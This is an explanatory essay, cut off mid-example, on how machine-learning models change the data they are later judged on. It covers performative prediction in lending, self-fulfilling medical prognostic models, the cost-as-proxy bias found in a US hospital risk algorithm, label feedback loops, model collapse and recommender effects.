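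Later researchers took up the idea as part of the theory of performative prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a model in which deployment changes only each group's share of the data, not the people within each group. Their test data are images of handwritten digits, so the results are evidence about the algorithms, not about customer behavior.

### What a loan does to the next credit score

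Liu, Dean and colleagues looked at the people who do get loans. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) they asked whether lending rules designed to be fair to a disadvantaged group leave its members better off afterwards. Their model gives a borrower a higher credit score after a repayment and a lower one after a default. In one of their settings a repayment adds 75 points and a default costs 150. For a borrower who repays with probability ρ, the expected change is

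75ρ − 150(1 − ρ),

which is positive only if ρ is above two thirds.

A bank that requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment therefore helps the borrowers it approves, and those right at the cut-off gain 30 points on average. But it also refuses applicants with a 67 to 80 per cent chance, who would have gained from a loan. Suppose a regulator requires equal approval rates in two groups, and the bank complies by lending to more members of the poorer one. Newly approved borrowers with a 70 per cent chance of repaying gain 7.5 points on average, while those with a 60 per cent chance lose 15. The same rule can raise or lower the group's average score, depending on how far the bank must lower its cut-off. This was the paper's main result, and it corrected a common assumption that equalising decisions today must do some good over time.

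The model covers only one round. Liu and other colleagues extended the question to many rounds in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making When Individuals Invest Rationally* (2020). They used Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury's 1993 economic model of affirmative action, in which people decide whether to acquire a qualification by weighing its cost against their chance of a reward.

In one example, a university admits students by their score on the SAT, an American admissions test. Qualified students in one group score above 1200, and in another group above 1500. The university starts with a cut-off of 1400. Students in the first group then have less reason to become qualified, because many who do will still score below the cut-off. The next year, the university sees fewer qualified applicants with scores between 1200 and 1500, so it raises the cut-off to 1500, which weakens the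 incentive again. When no single rule is best for every group, the process tends to have several possible end points, each favouring a different group.

Using a separate rule for each group as a remedy could backfire if no rule could judge applicants without error. A group that began with few qualified members could continue to have few, even though a common rule would have increased their number in the long run. Subsidising the qualification itself, for instance by helping to pay tuition at a good school, raised the disadvantaged group's qualification rate whether or not error-free judgement was possible. Both results assume that people know their chances and respond to them rationally, which is demanding for a teenager facing an unpublished admissions rule.

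### A forecast that raises its own default rate

In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought such cases into a single framework called performative prediction, in which a model changes the distribution of the outcomes it predicts or the features it uses. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences such as "I promise", which do something by being spoken.

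The framework uses θ for the parameters of the model, the numbers that the fitting procedure adjusts, and no longer for an applicant's hidden ability. A function called the distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of the data that appear once an institution deploys the model θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same whatever θ is. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, or penalty for error, on a data point z, the performative risk is

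PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(z; θ)],

the average loss of a model on the data that it brings about itself.

A simple loan example shows how this works. Suppose that all borrowers are alike and that the model is a single number θ, the predicted probability of default. The bank sets its interest rate from θ, and a higher rate makes default more likely, so that the actual probability is

p(θ) = 0.10 + 0.5θ.

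Before the bank had a model, it charged everyone the base rate and 10 per cent defaulted, so its first forecast is 0.10. The bank raises the interest rate accordingly, and 15 per cent default. It retrains on the new data and forecasts 0.15, which leads to 17.5 per cent. The next forecasts are 0.175 and 0.1875, and the sequence settles at 0.20, because a forecast of 0.20 produces a default rate of 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

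A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its deployment produces would leave it unchanged. This model is stable, and it is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that its forecasts match the observed frequencies. It predicts that 20 per cent of borrowers will default, and 20 per cent do. But the price the bank charges causes half of those defaults. A validation team that compares forecasts with outcomes will find nothing to correct, and the bank may even conclude that its original forecast of 10 per cent was too low.

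With squared error as the loss, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = p(θ)(1 − 2θ) + θ² = 0.10 + 0.3θ.

The mean squared error is 0.16 at the stable forecast of 0.20 and 0.10, the lowest value possible, at a forecast of zero. A forecast of zero is badly calibrated, since 10 per cent of borrowers still default, but nobody pays a surcharge. Retraining never finds this better solution because it treats the latest data as fixed, and 0.20 is the best forecast for the data that the 0.20 model produced. The performatively optimal model is the one that does best when each model is judged on the data it produces, and it need not be the stable model.

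Optimal here means only having the smallest error. If the price effect were stronger, with p(θ) = 0.10 + 0.9θ, the risk would be 0.10 + 0.7θ − 0.8θ², which reaches its minimum of zero at a forecast of 1. The bank would predict that every borrower will default, charge them accordingly, and be right every time. Retraining would slowly approach the same point. A bank that judged its model by accuracy alone would rate it perfect, even though no bank would want this result.

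### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which repeated retraining converges. In each round the institution picks the model with the lowest average loss on the data that its last model produced:

θ_(t+1) = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_t)} [ℓ(z; θ)].

The condition compares how strongly the world reacts to the model with how strongly the model reacts to the data. The world's reaction is ε, the smallest number for which

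W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

for any two models θ and θ′. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. The model's reaction depends on the loss. The slope of the loss must not change by more than β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters, a property called joint smoothness. The loss must also be γ-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least γ everywhere and so has one clear lowest point. If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model θ_PS, and retraining approaches it from any starting point:

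‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^t · ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖.

This is the equation e_t = k^t · e_0 again, with εβ/γ as an upper limit on k. In the loan example, ε is 0.5 and both β and γ are 2, so k is 0.5. The distance to the stable forecast of 0.20 halves each round, from 0.10 to 0.05 to 0.025. Calling this loop self-correcting would be misleading, because as the forecast approaches 0.20 it moves away from 0.10, the default rate borrowers would have had at the base price.

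The proof relies heavily on strong convexity. If the loss is nearly flat around its lowest point, a tiny change in the data can move the best model a long way, which then shifts the next round of data. Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner note in their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) that ordinary convexity, which allows such flat stretches, isn't sufficient for finding stable points.

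A second theorem limits the distance between the stable model and the optimal one to 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the loan example, where L is 1, the limit is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.2. If the world hardly reacts to the model, ε is small and the stable model is nearly as good as the optimal one. When the world reacts strongly, the limit is too loose to be of much use.

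If ε is too large, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app forecasts the chance θ that a road will be congested, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high, so that the actual chance is 1.1 − 1.2θ. A forecast of 0.5 would be correct. But if the app starts at 0.40, retraining gives 0.62, then 0.36, then 0.67, and the swings grow until the forecast jumps between 0 and 1. Standard retraining like this fits each model only to data from the latest round. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that also using data from earlier rounds leads to a stable point in a broader class of problems, and can converge faster than the best possible guarantee for standard retraining. If the navigation app trains on an equal mix of the last two rounds, its forecasts run 0.40, 0.62, 0.49, 0.44, 0.55 and 0.51,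 and the swings die out. Mixing old and new data steadies forecasts that overshoot, but it doesn't steady forecasts that push the outcome just as strongly in their own direction.

### Medical models that stay accurate while patients do worse

In medicine, a forecast can lead a hospital to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when a hospital deploys a prediction model once and never retrains it. In its main example, which is hypothetical, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the side effects are severe. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better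 to radiation, so the hospital now treats the patients who gain little from it and withholds it from those who would benefit.

Hospitals' usual check of such models would not reveal this. It measures discrimination, the ability to rank patients, using the AUC. Here, the AUC is the probability that the model predicted a better outcome for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

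Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and 60 per cent of these patients survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive with it and 25 per cent without it. The AUC is 0.60 when the hospital treats everyone and rises to 0.68 after deployment, because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. Overall survival falls from 50 to 42.5 per cent.

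van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this is no oddity. If a treatment helps every patient at least a little, and doctors reserve it for those with good forecasts, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. That holds for models that ranked patients well on the old data and for models that ranked them badly, so a good validation study beforehand gives no protection. In simulations, harmful models with a stable or rising AUC appeared without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

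A rising AUC can also be good news. What it means depends on who received the treatment before and who receives it now:

| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with good forecasts | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with poor forecasts | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
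| Patients with poor forecasts | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. In the last row, a new treatment goes to the patients at highest risk. If it works, their outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the model distinguishes the groups less accurately.

Calibration is a more sensitive test. The radiotherapy model predicted 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and after deployment only 25 per cent survived, so an analyst who checked calibration would notice a change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, because it either left treatment decisions as they were or changed them only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A model that changes outcomes, for better or worse, must therefore lose its calibration. The stable loan model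 is consistent with this because, although it was calibrated after deployment, it would have been wrong about borrowers in the years before the model, only 10 per cent of whom defaulted.

These results are for a deliberately simple setup, in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. The table's conclusions may not hold for real policies, which are more complicated. The paper does not document patients harmed by a particular model, but it does show that doctors use forecasts in this way. For example, they use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

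Retraining can make such a mistake permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that helps to decide who receives ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. Using records from 2015 to 2020, the model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital's cut-off is 10 per cent, so from 2020 to 2025 such patients do not get ECMO, and they die. The retrained model then puts their chance at zero. Withholding ECMO caused the outcome the model learned from and hid how these patients would have fared with treatment. ECMO may have improved enough in those years to save some of them, but the hospital cannot tell because it treated none. Like the lender with 20 trial loans, the hospital acted on an estimate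 close to its cut-off and so stopped collecting the evidence that could have corrected it.

### A readmission model that looks wrong because it works

The readmission model from the hospital review has the opposite problem. Suppose it gives a group of patients a 30 per cent risk of returning to hospital within a month. Nurses visit everyone above 20 per cent, and the visits halve the risk. Only 15 per cent of the group return, so the model appears to have overestimated their risk by a factor of two. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert et al., 2019) gives the general rule that the more effective the model and the treatment that follows it, the faster the model will seem to degrade.

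A hospital can respond in two bad ways. It may withdraw the model for poor accuracy and lose its benefit, or it may retrain the model, which then predicts 15 per cent. The patients fall below the cut-off, so the nurses stop visiting and 30 per cent return. After the next retraining, the model predicts 30 per cent again. The hospital alternates between helping these patients and neglecting them, even though each new model accurately summarises the data it was trained on.

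Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same pattern in a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors who see the warning give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure doesn't drop, and the warning looks like a false alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations. If they usually do and the model's accuracy falls, the most likely explanation may be that the treatment is working. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think this possibility deserves attention when researchers report that a widely used sepsis model performs badly. However, a poor model would also perform badly, and accuracy figures can't show which explanation is correct.

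Monitoring accuracy can therefore lead people to keep a harmful model or withdraw a useful one. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, plans for monitoring medical AI at the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency still centre on predictive performance.

### From the theorems to a real bank

According to Kehrenberg and colleagues' survey, much of this theory remains untested outside simulations. They know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. To collect one, an institution would have to deploy many different models and record the data that each produced, which would be expensive and perhaps unethical. The result would also apply only to the models it had tried. Most researchers instead take an existing dataset, such as a file of loan applicants, and add a formula for how people react. The most common formula assumes that applicants change their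 features to get a better decision, weighing the gain against the effort or expense of the change. These experiments can confirm that an algorithm converges under an assumed reaction, but a bank cannot use them to find its own ε.

Time is another obstacle. Repeated retraining needs a large new sample in every round, which according to the survey is practical only when samples are easy to obtain, in effect when they are simulated. The basic theory also assumes that people have finished reacting before the next round begins. Drivers may adjust to a navigation app within hours, but borrowers take years. In the loan example, if only half of the loan book carries the new price at each retraining, the forecast still ends at 0.20, but its distance from that value shrinks by a quarter per round instead of a half. A bank that retrained once a year would need about eight years to close nine tenths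 of the gap. Very few banks would keep everything else constant for that long, so the stable point is better seen as the direction in which a system drifts than as a point it will reach.

The original theorem doesn't apply to modern neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. Some work accepts a weaker result, in which the model is only approximately stable. Another approach is to require the loss to be convex in the model's outputs instead, which is true for many networks, and to measure how the world reacts to those outputs. This approach is also more realistic, since borrowers respond to the rate they are offered and never see the parameters.

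Finding the optimal model is harder than finding a stable one. An analyst can check that a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produced and seeing whether it changes, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing what data every other possible model would have produced. The survey describes a workaround, which is to deploy a range of models, use the results to estimate the distribution map, and choose the model that does best according to the estimate. The loan bank could estimate the map from its first two rounds, in which a forecast of 0.10 led to 15 per cent defaults and a forecast of 0.15 led to 17.5 per cent. The line through those two points has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0.10, which matches the true formula.

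But the bank would have to act early. Once the forecast has settled at 0.20, every new loan carries the same price, and the bank can't tell from the data whether borrowers are simply risky or the price causes half the defaults. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as a lack of coverage, meaning that data from a single model cannot, in general, show what a different prediction would have caused. The problem resembles selective labels, except that the bank never observes how its borrowers would have done with a cheaper loan, rather than whether refused applicants would have repaid. Even the early calculation works only if nothing else changed between the rounds. If a recession began in the second year, the bank would mistake part of its effect for the effect of the price.

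### Removing the effect or putting it to use

Researchers disagree about whether performativity is a defect. Fybish and Susnjak report that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes two views. The mitigation view calls for modelling people's reactions to a forecast and adjusting the forecast to counteract them. The appraisal view accepts that predictions can change the world for the better. Khosrowi is satisfied with neither, because shaping a forecast to bring about good results may destroy its credibility, and cancelling all its effects gives up the good ones too.

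*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) offers the most precise version of removal. When a forecast changes the outcome, a correct forecast may not exist. For example, if the readmission model predicts more than 20 per cent, the true figure becomes 15 per cent, and if it predicts less, the true figure becomes 30 per cent. The paper's solution is to forecast the outcome separately for each action that might follow. "30 per cent without a follow-up visit and 15 per cent with one" remains true whatever the hospital decides. Climate scientists do the same when they project temperatures under several emissions scenarios. Medical researchers call this prediction under intervention, and Balcarcel and colleagues recommend it for intensive care. It requires data from randomised trials or strong assumptions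 about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

The method works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the listed action, and when no hidden cause influences both the action and the outcome. For the bank, forecasts at each interest rate would be enough if a risk score harmed borrowers only through the rate. If other lenders also see the score and cut the borrower's credit, the forecast affects the outcome by a second route and the problem returns.

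Boeken and colleagues prove that the standard ways of rewarding accurate forecasts can fail to encourage honesty, even when conditional forecasts are well defined. Suppose a forecaster earns more for accuracy, and a doctor must choose between a treatment that saves half of all patients and one that saves almost none. The second treatment's outcome is easier to predict. The forecaster can therefore earn more by understating the first treatment's success rate so that the doctor chooses the second. Nobody discovers the lie because nobody receives the first treatment. The researchers propose other scoring methods that avoid this problem, including one that ties the forecaster's reward to the decision-maker's goals.

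De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, reject the goal of making forecasts that don't affect outcomes. They have worked on machine learning for governments, where agencies usually build models to change something. For example, one system scores police officers for the risk of misconduct so that supervisors can step in. If it works, it prevents the misconduct it predicted, and nobody would want to correct for that effect. They think institutions should judge a model by whether it produces the intended effects, compared with the practice it replaced. They describe a system for reducing pretrial detention that passed this test because it led to a smaller and more equitable jail population than the existing rule.

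The two positions rely on the same estimates but use them differently. An agency that wants to use the effect of a forecast has to know how large that effect is, so it needs the estimates for each possible action that Boeken and colleagues want to publish. A conditional forecast leaves the choice of action to someone else, whereas De Unánue and Sobrino would build the goal into the system and treat the choice of goal as a political decision that belongs to the people with a stake in it.

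Their test would catch the stable loan model because, however well calibrated, it doubles defaults compared with the old practice of charging everyone the base rate. But the bank can make that comparison only if it has kept its records from before the model, and it has a reason to care only if the extra defaults cost more than the higher rates bring in. A firm with enough performative power, the ability to change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm, may prefer to keep the effect.

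## How past practice becomes the model's standard

The stable loan model looked accurate because its own prices caused half the defaults it predicted. A model can also look accurate because its developers test it against the same past decisions it learned from. This can happen without a feedback loop, though a loop can make it worse.

Suppose a health insurer wants software to decide claims. Its developers first choose a target, the quantity the model will predict. They want to predict whether a claim is valid, but the files record only whether a reviewer paid or denied it. They therefore use the reviewer's decision as a proxy, a measurable quantity in place of the one that matters, and every past decision becomes a label. Next they choose the categories: codes for the diagnosis, treatment and clinic, and two possible outcomes. They leave out anything without a code, such as a reviewer's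 doubts about a denial. Finally, they test the model on files they had set aside and count how often it agrees with the reviewers.

Suppose the reviewers denied 200 of 1,000 claims, and their only errors were 50 wrongful denials. If the test measures agreement with the reviewers, a model that copies every decision scores 100 per cent, while one that judges every claim correctly scores 95 per cent, so the developers discard the more accurate model. The model can also end up stricter than the reviewers. If they denied 60 per cent of a certain kind of claim, and nothing in the files distinguishes the ones they paid, the model matches their decisions most often by denying every claim of that kind.

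Insurers use AI products to deny claims. In written testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) warned that AI will deny the claims of patients whom people unjustly denied in the past "at scale, forever", unless these systems are realigned with society's goals.

Fixed categories are harder to notice than wrong labels. In *Algorithmic injustice*, Birhane argues that categories "simplify and freeze" complicated histories, and that people gradually forget the moral and political choices behind the categories. Some software, for example, classifies people by gender using definitions that exclude trans people. More data will not correct such a system, because every new record has to fit the same definitions.

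### Spending in place of need

The best-documented case of a misleading target comes from American hospitals. Many run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

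The data covered the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year.

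The algorithm predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. These gaps arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain the lower cost, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

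A simple formula shows why better forecasting could not have helped. Let h be a patient's number of conditions, p the yearly cost of treating one condition fully, and s the share of that treatment the patient actually receives. Spending is then

C = p · s · h,

and a programme that admits everyone with predicted spending of at least c admits patients with

h ≥ c / (p · s).

If p is $2,000 and c is $8,000, a patient who receives full treatment qualifies with four conditions, while one who receives 80 per cent of that treatment needs five. A model that predicted spending more accurately would only apply this double standard more precisely.

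Obermeyer and colleagues then estimated how many Black patients the software had passed over. In a simulation, they replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No hospital made this change, although people often quote the figures as the results before and after a correction. The simulation also used patients' actual illnesses during the year, which a model would have had to predict.

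The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data to see what a model could achieve, changing only the target each was trained to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
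| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for care management. The change reduced the programme's intended savings only slightly. Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the patients selected by the health-based model had almost as much avoidable spending as those selected by the cost-based one.

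The new target is still a proxy, because a chronic condition enters the records only after someone has diagnosed it. Patients who seldom see a doctor may therefore still look healthier than they are. The choice of inputs also affects who gets selected, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the hospital case to examine how. For example, distance from a clinic may help predict spending but be only weakly related to illness, so adding it could make a cost model predict spending more accurately but select patients less well.

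The study measured the effect of a proxy without any feedback loop. But a loop could form even without retraining, because this year's spending is an input to next year's score. Patients in the programme have more primary care appointments, which raises their spending, and fewer emergencies, which lowers it. Whether the programme raises or lowers a patient's next score depends on which effect is larger.

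### What the company and regulators did

The researchers contacted the software's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The test used existing records, so it doesn't show how many more patients received care.

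The paper does not name the manufacturer. Wyden (2024) identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurance group UnitedHealth, in a statement as chair of the Senate finance committee. Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* that the state's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019, asking the company to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it. The researchers offered other developers free help, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*.

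More than four years later, Obermeyer said in written testimony that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that many developers still sold predictions of cost as predictions of "health needs". He also testified that it was unclear whether the algorithm in the study was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*. The researchers had found a workable correction within months, but hospitals could benefit from it only if the companies adopted it.

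Checking a target for bias has since become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) describes a method that compares possible targets before anyone builds the full model. In a test on the health-cost problem, the method identified the least biased of three possible targets using 1,024 patient records, 3 per cent of those available.

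### Labels written by an earlier model

In the hospital and insurance examples, people produced the records. But models now label photographs, translate text and write articles, and developers collect the results from the internet to train new models. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) examines when training on such output makes an existing bias grow.

The procedure starts with a dataset that people have labelled. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k more. Developers add both to the dataset and train a new model on everything collected so far. The images or prompts always come from the same source, so only the labels can drift.

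In a hypothetical dataset of photographs of women in medical uniform, two thirds of the women are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures tells them apart. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels every new photograph "nurse". If developers double the dataset by adding photographs labelled this way, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67 to 83 per cent. A model that instead picks labels at random, in the proportions it learned, gets more photographs wrong but keeps the share at 67 per cent.

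Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if the bias of its models never differs from the bias of their training data by more than a small amount δ. They prove that, if δ does not grow as the dataset grows, the bias of every later model stays within

(m + k)/m · δ

of the bias in the human labels. The worst case explains the formula. Let b be the excess bias in the dataset once it has settled, and q = k/(m + k) the share of new labels that come from the model. The model's excess is then b + δ, and human labels have none, so b = q(b + δ). Solving for b gives a model excess of δ/(1 − q), which equals the limit above. If the model supplies half of the new labels, the limit is 2δ, and if it supplies 80 per cent, the limit is 5δ. Without any new human labels, m is zero and the formula gives no limit.

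The researchers tested this on three tasks. In the first, half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80 per cent of new labels, the share of images labelled "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy had improved by 1.6 points because the dataset was ten times larger.

The second task used photographs of activities such as cooking, and the researchers selected activities in which women predominated. People had labelled 70 per cent of the subjects female. The first model labelled 90 per cent female, and after 16 rounds of feedback the figure was 97 per cent, so 20 of the 27 points of excess were present before any feedback. With δ at 20 points, the theorem's limit exceeded 100 per cent and therefore did not constrain the result. In activities dominated by men, the labels shifted towards men.

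In the third task, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completed sentences taken from the web. The results depended on the method used to choose its words. Nucleus sampling picks each word at random from the most likely candidates, while beam search looks for the most probable sentence overall. The human text contained an average of 0.1 quotation marks per completion. Over the rounds, the model's average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. With beam search, the share of completions containing toxic language fell from 14.5 to 11.5 per cent, although the human figure was 23 per cent. A feedback loop can thus reduce something undesirable while making the model's output less like its data.

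Deliberately overtraining the model made it memorise more of its examples and reduced the final number of quotation marks with beam search from 5.7 to 0.8. An overtrained model tends to echo individual examples instead of the most common pattern, so it behaves more like a sampler. But its text was less coherent and repeated the training data more often.

These experiments assume that people post model outputs without choosing among them, and that the share of new data produced by humans stays constant. Neither assumption holds on the internet. Users discard outputs they dislike, which could strengthen or weaken a bias, and the human share can fall quickly.

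### Model collapse and the value of human data

When models write whole documents, rare material can disappear. Suppose a dialect makes up 1 per cent of a collection, and a model that has learned this proportion exactly writes 100 new documents. The chance that none of them is in the dialect is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If that happens and developers train the next model only on those documents, it cannot learn the dialect. Generating more documents makes losing this dialect less likely, but proportionally rarer material still faces the same risk.

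When models are trained on earlier models' output, rare cases disappear first, and later models produce less and less variety. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a language model on Wikipedia text and each successor on its predecessor's output. Quality declined over the generations, but much less when they kept 10 per cent of the original text in every round.

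A simpler problem shows what human data contribute. Suppose each model estimates one average from its training records and then generates a new batch of records around its estimate, with the same spread as the originals. Set the first model's expected squared error at 1. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds another 1. If developers keep all the batches, batch t makes up only 1/t of the data and adds 1/t², so the total error is

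1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Training data, with batches of equal size | Error of the 100th model |
|---|---|
| Only the latest model-written batch | 100 |
| One human batch and all later model-written batches | 1.63 |
| The same, but half of each later batch is human | about 0.06 |
| Human batches only | 0.01 |

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved the same contrast for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and found it in experiments with language models and image generators. Keeping the original human data stops the error from growing without limit. In the averaging example, though, the last model was still slightly worse than the first after 99 batches of model-written records, and only new human data improved it.

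*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) finds that even one synthetic example in a thousand can prevent a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with the earlier result, though it sounds more pessimistic. If a fixed share of the data comes from a source with a constant error, collecting more data does not dilute that error. In the averaging example, if one record in a thousand came from that source, a thousandth of its error would remain, which might not matter. "Collapse" in this paper means that improvement stops, whereas Shumailov and colleagues described models that deteriorate.

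An average also does not show which groups bear the loss. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) found that when successive models are trained on their predecessors' outputs, accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups can all decline, even if the original dataset was unbiased. They also found that developers could counter some of this by choosing representative batches of training data, but to do so developers must know which groups to protect.

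### Birhane's argument and the reply to it

In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane argues that people keep changing through their dealings with others, and that the same object can mean different things to different people, as a park bench does to a skateboarder and a homeless person. Automating a process requires understanding it completely, and nobody can completely understand a living person. A model therefore imposes order on something ambiguous. Its predictions about people are based on what others like them have done, and when institutions act on those predictions, those people have fewer chances to turn out differently. This objection would apply even if all the data came from humans and every label were correct.

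As evidence, Birhane cites a study by Salganik and colleagues, in which machine learning researchers used a rich dataset to predict life outcomes for children from vulnerable families. The best models did only slightly better than a simple benchmark. But Birhane grants that people have habits and that statistics can capture general tendencies, and does not oppose all machine classification. Those tendencies are enough for a lender or hospital to improve its average results. An applicant who would have been an exception is still harmed by the refusal, and this part of the argument does not depend on prediction being impossible.

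The hospital case supports only part of Birhane's view. The software did turn unequal access to care into a rule for allocating additional care, but it predicted spending accurately, and the mistake was choosing to predict spending.

People repeat the past too. Birhane quotes the historian Lorraine Daston, who calls this "a very human predicament", since "the only way we can generalize is on the basis of past experience". But Daston adds that intuitions about justice can change dramatically within a lifetime. A person may realize mid-career that an old practice is unfair, while a model keeps its target until someone replaces it.

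Human judgement corrected little of the hospital software's bias. Doctors saw their patients' records along with the scores, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have made the share 18.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so these differences do not reflect the doctors' judgement alone.

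The other reply is that people can inspect a target and change it. In his testimony, Obermeyer proposes that developers declare what their model predicts, and that buyers test its outputs against that declaration on independent data, overall and for protected groups. Buyers could do this without access to the model's inner workings. The test would expose a model that is sold as a measure of need but predicts cost, though it would not settle what the target should be.

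Birhane and Cummins (2019) argue in *Algorithmic Injustices* that institutions should ask why a pattern exists before they build a model on it. In the hospital case, asking this question identified patients who were ill but received too little care. California's Department of Health Care Services now looks for such people directly. Its monthly scoring of people on Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance for people on low incomes, is designed to find those at risk of poor outcomes or of using too few essential services, according to its *RSST Transparency Document* (2025).

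## How people and models learn from each other

Users of a video site or chatbot affect a model's training data through their choices, whereas borrowers and patients affect it mainly through what happens to them. Users' choices depend partly on what the system last showed them. If users also pick up tastes or opinions from its output, the next model is trained on data from people the last one influenced.

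### Two equally good videos

Recommender systems, which pick what each user sees next, are the most familiar case. When such a system shows a video, users click on it, and the system treats those clicks as evidence that it should show the video again.

Suppose a site offers two equally good videos, A and B, and lists the one with more clicks first. Suppose also that 70 per cent of visitors click the top video simply because it is on top, and the rest click the other. The first visitor happens to choose A. If A is n clicks ahead, the chance that B ever draws level is

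(0.3/0.7)^n.

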